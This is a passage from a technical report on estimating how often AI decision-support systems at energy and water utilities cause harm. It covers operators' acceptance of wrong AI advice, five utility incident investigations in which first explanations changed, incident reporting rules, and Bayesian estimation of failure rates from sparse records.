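The fault tree for the substation outage includes the operator's acceptance of a bad recommendation. To estimate the probability of that event, an analyst needs the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept. There is little direct evidence of this from control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to compare people who had an AI suggestion panel with people who didn't. A comparison like this can show whether advice helps overall, but to measure how often people accept wrong advice, researchers have to include wrong recommendations deliberately.

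The nearest figures come from other kinds of work:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, though there may have been too few cases to detect an effect.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rates of following wrong advice in the two groups were 9.0% and 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

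Rejecting correct advice has its own costs for a utility. An operator who ignores a sound warning leaves the failing bearing in service.

Analysts also need to check which decisions a published rate is based on. Suppose people make 100 decisions, receive wrong advice in 20 of them and follow it 7 times. They followed wrong advice in 7% of all decisions, but in 35% of the decisions where the advice was wrong, which is the rate analysts need for the fault tree.

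It is hard to judge whether these rates are too high or too low for trained operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while the other four studies all used experts on realistic tasks. This suggests that operators might do better than online participants.

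The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A control-room screen creates the same problem if it lets operators accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to reject it.

These rates don't apply if the operator's screen shows the same false readings that went into the forecast, as in the common cause failure at substation B. In that case, the analyst should use a probability close to 1.

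### Applying the results to a utility

An experiment estimates the chance of a failure given a condition, such as the chance that demand falls outside a forecast's range during a severe cold spell. It does not show how often the condition occurs, so a utility needs its own records to estimate that.

The same limit applies to the mix of attacks and faults, which dataset makers choose. Attacks make up 71% of the rows in the Mississippi State data and 60% in *Data4Cyber* (2026), a newer dataset for distribution grids. Attacks are far rarer in real operation, so a detector's published precision may not hold there.

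One detector in *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids* found 97% of the attacks in the Mississippi State data, and 93% of its "attack" labels were right. Its published scores imply that it mislabelled about 18% of natural events as attacks. If 1 event in 100 were an attack, as in the earlier base-rate example, then in 10,000 events it would find 97 of the 100 attacks but mislabel about 1,730 natural events, so only about 5% of its "attack" labels would be right. Even that figure assumes the detector would perform as well in service as it did on a random split of the data.

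The mix of normal operation, faults, weather and attacks can change which response policy is best. Aljumaily and colleagues compared sending every alarm to the security team with acting on the cause the software rated most likely, using made-up costs in which missing an attack was by far the most expensive mistake. When the four causes were equally common, acting on the software's answer cost about twice as much as sending every alarm to the security team (8.80 units against 4.28). When 88% of cases were normal and 2% were attacks, it cost less (1.34 against 1.59). Sending unclear cases to an analyst and waiting six hours cost less than either policy with both mixes, but the calculation did not include a cost for the delay.

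A utility can repeat the most useful of these experiments on its own systems. It can test a forecasting model on a substation and a year that were not in the model's training data. In a copy of the system that is disconnected from the grid, staff can freeze a meter's readings or shift them by a fixed amount, then check whether operators or monitoring software detect the change. Trainers can insert wrong recommendations in a control-room simulator and count how many the operators accept. Operators who expect a trick may be more alert than usual, so it helps to spread a few wrong recommendations across ordinary training sessions.

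## Incident investigations and first explanations that changed

Researchers know the cause of each failure in an experiment because they introduced it themselves. After a real incident, staff often begin by guessing the cause, and investigators can need months to find out whether the guess was right. The table lists five incidents at energy and water utilities.

| Incident | First explanation | Later finding | Time taken | Still unknown |
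|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | A contractor's mistake | An attack | More than three months of investigation | How the intruder got into one router |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Hacking from Russia | No evidence of an intrusion | 13 days | Why the pump failed |
| Oldsmar water plant, Florida, 2021 | An intruder raised a chemical dose | The FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion | 26 months until the FBI's public statement | Who or what changed the dose |
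| North American blackout, 2003 | None for the silent alarms; al-Qaeda claimed the blackout | A software bug and human errors | Nearly 8 months | Why some computer terminals failed and others didn't |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Sabotage or strange weather, among others | Excess voltage with many contributing causes | Nearly 11 months | Why some generators disconnected |

### Whether AI was involved

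None of the five is known to have involved AI. As of December 2026, no official investigation of an AI failure at an energy or water utility appears to have been published, although a full search of regulators' filings might find one.

The closest recent reports cover other subjects. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) covers the New York audit mentioned earlier, which looked at utilities' use of AI in general. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes data centres that suddenly stopped drawing 3 gigawatts from PJM, a large US grid. Data centres may run AI, but these were customers of the grid, and no utility's AI system had failed.

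AI systems at utilities may have failed even though no investigations have been published. A utility that didn't save its model's forecast may have recorded an AI failure as an operator's mistake.

Incidents that didn't involve AI can still test the classification method, because most of its steps are the same for any software. Stolen passwords, failed communications links and wrong settings cause trouble in control rooms with or without AI. But these older cases can't show whether investigators would recognise drift or poisoned training data, or how they would handle a language model that gives a different answer when asked the same question again.

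### The second Polish plant

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar sites and a large combined heat and power plant in Poland. (Accounts of who did it differ: The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports a formal attribution to Russia's Federal Security Service, while SecurityWeek's *Novel Private APN Pivot Let Hackers Sabotage Second Polish Energy Facility* names a hacking group called Sandworm.)

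At about seven that morning, a smaller plant that heats the homes of some 50,000 people lost its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. Operators restored both quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event "for informational purposes only", according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

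CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, knew about the other attacks and decided to treat the shutdown as a possible attack too. Bayes' rule supports that decision. In the earlier example, 1 in 100 comparable failures was an attack, and a clue 20 times as likely in an attack as in other failures raised the probability of an attack to 17%. If the base rate rises to 1 in 5 on a day when intruders have hit dozens of similar sites, the same clue raises the probability to 83%.

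The investigators worked backwards from the damage and used the plant's network logs to trace the intruder's commands to a small industrial controller with a built-in cellular modem. The intruder had corrupted the part of the controller's memory that it needs to start, and a laboratory could not recover any data from the device.

The investigators first suspected that someone had accidentally left the controller open to the internet. They checked which devices of that type had been visible at Polish internet addresses and ruled this out. They then learned that the controller held a SIM card for a private cellular network, which the local electricity distributor used to communicate with remote sites. This led them to a router on the same network at one of the wind farms.

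The intruder had reset that router to its factory settings, which would normally have destroyed its logs. But it ran an older version of its software that kept the event log through a reset. The log showed repeated logins during December. Investigators matched these with the mobile operator's records and with the times of events inside the plant, and arrived at the following sequence:

- **18 December:** The intruder begins scanning the private network from the wind farm and finds the plant's controller, which still has its default administrator password.
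- **21 December:** On a Sunday, the intruder scans the plant's internal network. In one part of it the scan starts with the main control system, which suggests that the intruder already knew where to look.
- **25 December:** The intruder connects to three Siemens controllers.
- **29 December, about 5:30:** The intruder returns, stops the controllers that run the turbine and the water treatment, and locks them with a password. Automated commands also reset ten pieces of network equipment and give them unreachable addresses.
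- **29 December, about 7:30:** Staff begin repairs while the intruder is still in the network. The intrusion continues until about 10:10.

A contractor could easily stop a controller by mistake, but would be very unlikely to accidentally lock several controllers with a password and make ten other devices unreachable. These details should have raised doubts about the first explanation as soon as anyone noticed them.

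The repairs also destroyed evidence. Staff restored the Siemens controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs. Siemens confirmed that no one could recover them, so investigators had to rely on what staff remembered about the stopped and locked controllers. The staff had good reason to hurry because homes needed heat in midwinter. A utility that has prepared and practised a quick way to copy the logs can avoid having to choose between restoring service quickly and keeping evidence in an emergency.

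CERT Polska could not determine how the intruder learned the router's password, or whether a flaw in the router made the password unnecessary. It also could not determine whether the intruder changed anything on two motor drives, or what the intruder did on Christmas Day, though reconnaissance is the most likely explanation. The team did not attribute this attack to anyone.

None of these gaps affects the main classification. Under the rules given earlier, the cause would be "adversarial and operational", because the intruder depended on a default password and on a private network whose settings let any device contact any other. CERT Polska's survey found that such settings were common in Poland.

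The public learned the details on 8 August 2026, more than seven months after the attack, although The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026) notes that Poland's prime minister had mentioned a second plant in January. There might have been no investigation if the plant had not reported what seemed to be a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska therefore wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record contrasts this with the narrower reporting duties in the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2.

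### The Illinois water pump

In Illinois, officials made the opposite mistake. On 10 November 2011, a state intelligence centre circulated a note headed "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". The centre alleged that someone at a Russian internet address had broken into a small water district's control system and made it switch on and off until a pump burned out. The note leaked, and according to Krebs on Security's *DHS Blasts Reports of Illinois Water Station Hack* (2011), news outlets quickly took up the story.

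The US government's response team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, learned of the note on 16 November. It first examined a log file and found nothing in it to support the claim. A team then interviewed staff at the site, inspected the equipment and collected more logs. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, states that ICS-CERT and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen passwords or wrongdoing by the system's supplier. The original note had relied on "raw, unconfirmed data".

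The agencies also concluded that there had been no "malicious or unauthorized traffic from Russia". They did not explain where the Russian address had come from, and their wording does not rule out an authorised person logging in from there. Because an address can show where a connection came from but not whether it was authorised, a list of possible causes should include an employee or supplier travelling abroad as well as a foreign hacker.

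ICS-CERT was still trying to find out why the pump had failed when it published its bulletin. The right label at that point was "undetermined: accidental or operational". Investigators had good evidence against an attack, but the water district could not tell from it whether to replace a worn part or change how staff ran the pump.

### The disputed intruder at Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had taken control of the plant's computer remotely and raised the level of sodium hydroxide (lye), which controls the water's acidity and is dangerous at high doses. The operator immediately lowered the level. Three days later, *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) described a "hacker" who had been connected for three to five minutes.

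The Washington Times (2021) reported that US agencies blamed "unidentified cyber actors" on 11 February and pointed to poor password security and an outdated operating system. Those weaknesses could have let an intruder in, but they are poor evidence that an intrusion happened, because the plant would have had them even if an employee had changed the setting by mistake.

Water-ISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, raised the possibility of human error early on. The level had been 100 parts per million. Someone who meant to enter 111 but failed to delete the last two zeros would have entered 11,100, the figure in The Washington Times. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* gives 11,000, which would fit an intended value of 110. These matches suggest a typing error, but an intruder could also have typed either number. A typing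 error alone would not explain the remote user whom the operator reported seeing, though Water-ISAC suggested that this could have been an authorised connection.

The public account changed in 2023, when Oldsmar's former city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that the FBI had concluded after a four-month investigation that the attack "didn't happen" (ABC Action News, *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*). He told a conference that an employee had probably been banging on the keyboard.

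The headline of Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) goes further than the FBI did. The FBI said it "was not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion, which is different from finding that there was none. According to the report, the FBI did not say when it had finished investigating or why it had not published its findings. The sheriff's office said its own case was still open.

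The best label for Oldsmar is "undetermined: adversarial or operational". Records of remote logins and of activity at the plant's own keyboard might show which it was, but the FBI has not said which records it had or what they contained. Officials continued to use the case as an example of a cyberattack. The director of CISA cited it at a budget hearing to support a $1 billion grant programme, and an environmental official mentioned it when announcing new rules for water utilities.

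### The silent alarms of 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. One of its causes was an alarm system in Ohio that stopped working without alerting anyone. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

At 14:14, the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stalled while processing an event. It produced no more alarms, and incoming data piled up until the software's storage overflowed. Operators saw no warnings and assumed all was well. The main server failed at 14:41, and the stalled program moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

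FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the servers. They restarted the main one at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the control room about them. Meanwhile, a neighbouring utility had phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, for which FirstEnergy had no alarm. Operators dismissed warnings like this one based on their outdated information.

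Four days after the blackout, an Egyptian media outlet published a message in which al-Qaeda supposedly claimed responsibility. An internet worm called Blaster had also begun to spread the week of the blackout, which was another reason to suspect an attack. The task force found no evidence that malicious actors or computer worms had contributed to the blackout.

CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that as late as November, it was still unclear whether the alarm software itself was at fault. General Electric, which had supplied the software, and a contractor then found a bug after weeks of searching millions of lines of code. A FirstEnergy spokesman quoted in Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* said the bug had never surfaced before the day of the blackout. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, but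 in a different way.

The investigation's security team found no evidence of an attacker, but its search was limited. It used interviews, intelligence reports and a study of how Blaster had spread, and decided that it did not need to analyse logs from routers, firewalls or FirstEnergy's control system. Its conclusion is still convincing, mainly because the bug and the known human errors explain what happened, but the missing log analysis would have mattered much more if nobody had found the bug.

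An analyst would classify the alarm failure as accidental. Other failures that day were operational. An engineer at the regional grid coordinator had switched off automatic runs of the state estimation software, a normal step in correcting an error, but went to lunch without switching them back on. Staff did not notice for over an hour. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines. A single label for the whole blackout would hide these differences, so each failure needs its own record.

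FirstEnergy's system had no means of warning operators that its alarms had failed. An AI alarm assistant could also fail silently. A utility can guard against this by sending the assistant a test event every few minutes and sounding a separate alarm if nothing appears.

### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A social media message blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" and named Portugal's grid operator, REN, as its source. Spain in English's *Portugal’s REN denies claiming Iberian blackout caused by ‘rare atmospheric phenomenon’* (2025) reports that REN denied issuing it. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, but a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, according to Ara's *The National Court will investigate the blackout* (2025).

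The Spanish government presented its findings after 49 days. More than 75 people had looked for signs of an attack at the grid operator, regional control centres and power plants. They found security weaknesses but no evidence that an attack had caused the blackout, according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025). The judge closed the sabotage inquiry in January 2026 for lack of even "minimal indications", according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). The grid operator's early statement was consistent with this evidence, but the operator made it long before anyone could have checked all those sites.

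A European panel of 49 experts then published the final technical report on 20 March 2026. A summary from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes a blackout with no single cause (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026).

Grid voltage has to stay within limits, and equipment can lower it by absorbing reactive power. Many of Spain's renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Staff had to connect other voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and had connected only about 58% of it when the voltage began its final rise. Earlier that day, operators had damped unusual swings in the grid, but their actions also raised the voltage.

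When the voltage got too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Three groups of disconnections removed 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

Many generators had protection settings that did not match the requirements or the grid's needs. Those settings are operational causes, while the equipment trips and unexpected swings may have been accidental. The blackout therefore belongs in a combined category, although investigators can't classify every disconnection.

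Some of the missing evidence had never been recorded. According to the final report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), the owners of certain generating units had no fault recordings, so the panel could not determine why those units had disconnected. Clocks at different sites also differed too much to establish the exact order of many events. Paul McArdle of WattClarity questions how complete the panel's diagram of causes can be given these problems. His doubt is reasonable for individual generators, but it applies less to the finding about excess voltage, which many separate measurements support.

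Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel also had trouble getting data from several Spanish network and generating companies, though it got what it needed from Portugal and France in good time. The panel said that its report does not assign liability. Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC (2026), was still opening proceedings over the blackout in April 2026.

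### Records that changed the conclusion

In Poland, the most useful records were outside the damaged plant, in a wind farm's router and a mobile operator's logs. The 2003 investigators needed the supplier's source code, and the Iberian panel needed measurements from many companies. Similarly, when a utility buys its forecasting model, the supplier may hold the only copy of an earlier version. The contract should therefore specify which records the supplier must keep and how quickly the utility can get them.

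Investigators lacked records for several different reasons, and each has its own remedy:

| What happened to the record | Case | Precaution for a utility |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder destroyed it | Gateway controller in Poland | Send a copy of each log entry to a separate server as it is written |
| Staff erased it during repairs | Siemens controllers in Poland | Copy the logs before resetting the equipment |
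| Nobody recorded it | Some generators in Spain | Install fault recorders and synchronise their clocks |
| Investigators left it unread | Router and firewall logs in 2003 | Keep logs until someone has settled the cause |
| The agency did not publish it | FBI findings on Oldsmar | Agree in advance what investigators will share with the utility |

The state centre in Illinois drew the wrong conclusion from information it already had about the water district, and more records would not have been enough to correct it. ICS-CERT corrected the mistake by talking to the people who ran the system and looking at the equipment, which an analyst who only reads logs can't do.

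### Why these cases can't give an error rate

First explanations can be wrong in either direction. The Polish plant's staff mistook an attack for an accident, while Illinois officials reported an attack for which federal investigators found no evidence. An error rate calculated from these five cases would be unreliable, because they became known for unusual reasons. The Illinois note leaked to the press. The Polish shutdown happened on the same day as a major series of attacks, and on another day investigators might have accepted the contractor's mistake as the cause.

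Ordinary errors are much less likely to become public. A utility that suspects an intruder for a week and then finds a loose cable has little reason to announce the error, and one that wrongly blames a contractor may never discover the mistake.

A utility can learn more about its own errors by having someone who doesn't know the original labels reclassify a random sample of closed cases from the surviving records. The sample should include routine cases that nobody questioned, because an undetected attack would be filed among them. If the records don't support any label, the reviewer should change the entry to "undetermined" before anyone uses it to estimate how often each cause occurs.

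## Estimating failure frequency from local records

Once a utility has checked the labels on its closed cases, it can count them. To turn the count into a frequency, it also needs the exposure, which is the amount of operation during which someone was counting failures. Three failures may be a poor record for a forecasting model over four years but a good one over forty. Exposure is usually measured in system-years, where one system-year is one AI system running for one year.

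The fictional distribution utility has run its forecasting model for four years. In that time, the model has made 1,500 switching recommendations, including three harmful ones that would have overloaded equipment if an operator had carried them out. The analyst can write this as three harmful recommendations in four system-years or as 1 in 500 recommendations. The choice matters if the utility extends the model to more substations. At 1 in 500, doubling the number of recommendations should double the number of harmful ones, but a rate per system-year would not reflect that increase.

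### The utility's own logs and tickets

The model's log is the best starting point because it contains both the recommendations and the exposure, but it doesn't record which recommendations were harmful. For an accepted recommendation, the analyst compares the transformer's actual load with its limit, while for a refused one, the analyst has to work out what the load would have been. If substation B peaked at 35 MW that evening and the 8,000 customers who stayed on substation A used 23 MW, the transfer would have put 58 MW on a transformer that can carry 55 MW, so the recommendation counts as harmful even though nothing went wrong.

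The number of operator overrides is an unreliable estimate of how often the model fails, because operators sometimes refuse good advice and accept bad advice. Overrides can also rise simply because a new shift trusts the model less. An override is more useful if the operator also records a reason.

The analyst needs to sort control-room alarms before counting them, since one overload can set off dozens. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model or a person did the switching that caused it, so the analyst has to match its time with the model's log.

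Maintenance tickets are the main record for a model that predicts equipment failures. A needless warning leads to a ticket on which the crew reported no fault, and a missed failure leads to an emergency repair with no earlier warning. The exposure is the number of machines the model monitored and how long it monitored them. Utilities could make these errors much easier to count by printing the ID number of the model's recommendation on each ticket.

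### Misoperations and control-centre outages

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid and collects extensive failure data. Its best example of a failure count with known exposure covers protection systems, the relays and related equipment that disconnect faulty parts of the grid. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) describes a misoperation as a protection system failing to perform as desired and causing unnecessary outages.

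NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the total number of times protection systems operated, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). In the Midwest, the annual rate fell to nearly 6% in 2024, according to MRO's *Addressing misoperations risk through data quality outreach and collaboration*. WECC, the reliability body for western North America, counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. With 53 events, chance alone would move that rate only between about 3.4% and 5.3%. A utility with only three harmful AI recommendations on record can't estimate its failure rate nearly as precisely.

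These rates describe relays, not AI, and a utility should not substitute them for its own rates. They also leave out much of the grid, because NERC's data cover high-voltage transmission and the power stations that support it, while the law excludes local distribution facilities. The relay at substation B would therefore probably never appear in the data.

NERC (2026) is likely to make some optional fields on its misoperation form compulsory, add detail to others and possibly add new ones. The revision would probably take a couple of years and would be a good opportunity to add a field for AI, because nobody can recover that information later from forms that lacked it.

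Other NERC figures can serve as exposure for equipment failures. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 30,014 transmission circuits and 5,832 large transformers in 2024. These counts can change for administrative reasons. For example, the number of conventional generating units fell from 5,915 to 5,840 in a year, partly because of a correction to how companies report combined-cycle plants.

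Control-centre outages are closer to AI failures because they often begin in software. ReliabilityFirst's *Newsletter Issue 2* (2018) describes an analysis of 107 failures of energy management systems, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. Companies typically reported an outage if it lasted more than 30 minutes, and investigators then assigned it cause codes. NERC's *Industry Advisory*, which covers 74 such events, identifies software failure, testing and change management as the recurring causes.

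To calculate a rate from the 107 outages, an analyst needs to know how many control centres were reporting and for how many years. Trends are also hard to interpret. A new version of the reporting standard, which took effect in April 2019, clarified that companies must report a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting 30 minutes or more. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* warns that this may have changed how companies interpret the need to report partial losses. If an AI alarm assistant failed for an hour while the ordinary alarms kept working, that would be a partial loss at most.

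### US disturbance reports

American electric utilities must report serious disturbances to the Department of Energy. The current form, the *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, lists 27 criteria for filing. One is a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. Others involve an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW, or 200 MW for smaller systems.

The outage at substation B affected 20,000 customers and about 61 MW, which is below the size thresholds for reporting. But a separate criterion covers cyber events of any size that interrupt the operation of the electrical system. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Form Instructions* define a cyber event as a disruption caused by unauthorised access. The utility would have to report the outage if an intruder had falsified the load readings, but not if a communications fault had frozen them or a supervisor had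 hidden the upper estimate. Attacks will therefore make up a larger share of small events in these reports than they actually do, and an analyst who used the reports to estimate a base rate would overestimate how common attacks are.

Many of the causes on file must be initial explanations, because utilities have little time to investigate before they report. A utility has one hour to report the most urgent events and 72 hours to submit the final report, although it can file updates. The task force on the 2003 blackout needed nearly eight months to finish its report.

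The form has boxes for unknown causes, cyber events, equipment failures, weather, operator action and "other", but none for AI. If an operator accepted a bad recommendation from an AI system, the incident could be recorded under operator action. The narrative section might mention the model, but the department generally withholds that section from the public. According to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for community-owned utilities, the latest revision added sub-categories for some causes, so older reports are less detailed.

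Analysts who combine databases also have to check for duplicates. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* draws on disturbance reports, NERC event reports and misoperation data. The federal form for disturbance reports can also satisfy some of NERC's reporting rules, so one blackout may appear in two collections.

### AI incident databases

The public databases described earlier, such as the AI Incident Database, have the opposite weakness. Every entry involves AI, but nobody knows how many similar systems were running without trouble. Most entries depend on a published account, and people rarely publish one when a bad recommendation in a control room does no harm. A utility can search these databases for scenarios it has overlooked, but it can't get a failure rate from them.

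| Record | What it counts | Is exposure known? | Does it record AI involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model log | Forecasts and recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides | Advice that operators refused | Yes, from the model log | Yes, but often without a reason |
| Alarms | Readings outside their limits | Hours of operation | No, unless staff match the times |
| Maintenance tickets | Repairs and inspections | Machines watched, and for how long | Only if staff write it down |
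| NERC misoperation data | Protection systems that acted wrongly | Yes, total operations | No |
| Control-centre outage reports | Mostly losses of over 30 minutes | Only with a separate count of control centres | At best as a software failure |
| US disturbance reports | Events that meet any of 27 criteria | No | No box for it |
| AI incident databases | Publicly reported incidents | No | Yes |

### New reporting duties in New York and the EU

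On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. According to Utility Dive, utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will report twice a year and must specify the kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

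The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. The fictional utility's forecasting model would qualify. There is so little evidence about AI use at water utilities that even a plain list of uses would be an improvement.

An inventory could supply the exposure data that other databases lack, although it does not report failures. If 40 similar systems appear in two consecutive half-yearly reports, they have probably run for a combined total of about 20 system-years. Regulators would then need only a count of failures, based on a common definition, to calculate a statewide failure rate.

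A failure rate calculated from utilities' lists of their AI systems is accurate only if the lists are complete. New York Focus, a news site, describes an April 2025 audit in which the state comptroller found inadequate guidance and "non-existent training", and predicted that the state's inventory of its own agencies' AI would miss some uses. If utilities leave out systems but still report their failures, the calculated failure rate will be too high.

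The duty to report failures under the European Union's AI Act does not yet apply to most of the systems discussed here. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists record-keeping and incident reporting among the obligations for high-risk AI, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products with their own safety laws.

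The stand-alone group includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that only schedules maintenance transfers may fall outside it. Even if a system is in the group, the Act's infrastructure category covers only a "serious and irreversible" disruption. A three-hour power cut would probably not qualify, although a burnt-out transformer might count as serious harm to property, which is a separate ground for reporting.

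The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has the main duty to report incidents. A utility that uses the system has to inform both the provider and the authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will receive reports for the systems it supervises, including those built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. National authorities will handle most others, so a researcher may eventually have to collect incident reports from several places.

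Systems already on the market before the new dates can be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. For several years, the European reports will therefore cover only new and significantly altered systems. A utility that wants a failure rate before 2028 will have to rely on its own count of failures.

### From a count to a yearly rate

With only three failures, the simple average of 0.75 a year is unreliable, because one failure more or fewer would change it to 1.0 or 0.5. Analysts therefore combine the count with what they knew beforehand and report a range.

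The usual model assumes that failures happen independently at a constant rate λ. The number of failures k in an exposure of t system-years then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = (λt)ᵏ e^(−λt) ÷ k!

To express prior knowledge about λ, analysts use a gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b). Its average is a ÷ b, and it carries about as much weight as having already seen a failures in b system-years. It is convenient because its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Multiplying that by the Poisson formula, and dropping everything that doesn't involve λ, gives:

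λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with k added to a and t added to b. The calculation just adds the new failures to the old ones and the new exposure to the old exposure.

Suppose the industry prior for the fictional utility is Gamma(0.5, 2 system-years), which has a mean of 0.25 harmful recommendations per system-year. After the utility records three harmful recommendations in four system-years, the updated distribution is Gamma(3.5, 6). Its mean is 3.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.58 per system-year, and the true rate has a 90% probability of lying between about 0.18 and 1.17. A manager should see both ends of this range because the upper is more than six times the lower.

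The prior can matter as much as the data when failures are few:

| Prior | Average before | Average after 3 failures in 4 years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.5, 2) | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.18 to 1.17 |
| Gamma(5, 20) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.55 |
| Jeffreys, Gamma(0.5, 0) | None | 0.88 | 0.27 to 1.76 |

The first two priors have the same average, but the second has ten times the weight, so the utility's own records have little effect on the estimate. That weight would be reasonable if the prior came from twenty years of records on very similar systems. The third is the Jeffreys prior, which adds no exposure and is a standard choice for analysts who want the data to dominate. No public source appears to give an industry average for AI in control rooms, so a real utility would have to build one from shared records or expert judgement, and should show how much the estimate depends on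 it.

### From harmful recommendations to outages

A harmful recommendation causes an outage only if an operator accepts it. Suppose the utility inserted 20 wrong recommendations into training drills and operators accepted 4. For a proportion, the Jeffreys prior adds half a case to each side, so the estimate is 4.5 ÷ 21, or 0.21. The expected frequency of outages is:

0.58 × 0.21 ≈ 0.125 a year

That is one failure every eight years on average, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 11%. Uncertainty in both inputs gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30.

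The calculation includes two of the three events in the fault tree. It leaves out the chance that somebody notices the rising load in time, which the utility could also estimate from drills. Including that chance would lower the figure.

A more serious problem is the common cause failure described earlier, in which the operator's screen shows the same false readings. Suppose one of the three harmful recommendations came from such readings, and that this proportion stays the same in future. The acceptance probability is then close to 1 for a third of harmful recommendations and 0.21 for the rest, an average of 0.48. The expected frequency more than doubles, to 0.28 outages a year. A drill can't reveal this higher acceptance probability unless the trainers falsify the operator's screen as well as the recommendation.

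### What zero attacks can show

Of the utility's three harmful recommendations, one is labeled accidental, one operational, and none adversarial. The third is undetermined because staff restored the server before anyone copied its logs.

A utility that has seen no attacks in four years could still face up to 0.75 attacks a year, at 95% confidence. If attacks happen at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ), which falls to 5% when 4λ is about 3. To lower the limit to 0.1 attacks a year, the utility would need 30 system-years without an attack.

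With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated attack rate is 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 a year, which matches the outage frequency only by coincidence. If someone recovers data from a meter and relabels the undetermined event as an attack, the estimate triples to 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 a year. The total rate of harmful recommendations stays at 0.58 a year, because relabelling changes a failure's recorded cause without adding a failure.

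Utilities can decide whether to retrain the model or give operators a better display while the label is still in dispute, because that decision depends mostly on the total number of failures. But whether to install a new intrusion-detection system may depend almost entirely on one case.

The factor of three also comes partly from the prior. Giving every cause its own Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary failure to each, so the separate rates add up to more than the total. To avoid this, the analyst can divide the industry prior equally among the three causes. The attack estimate then starts at 0.03 a year and rises to 0.19 after the relabelling, a factor of seven. Neither answer is wrong, but a single event can change the estimate greatly, and the size of the change depends on which prior the analyst chose beforehand.

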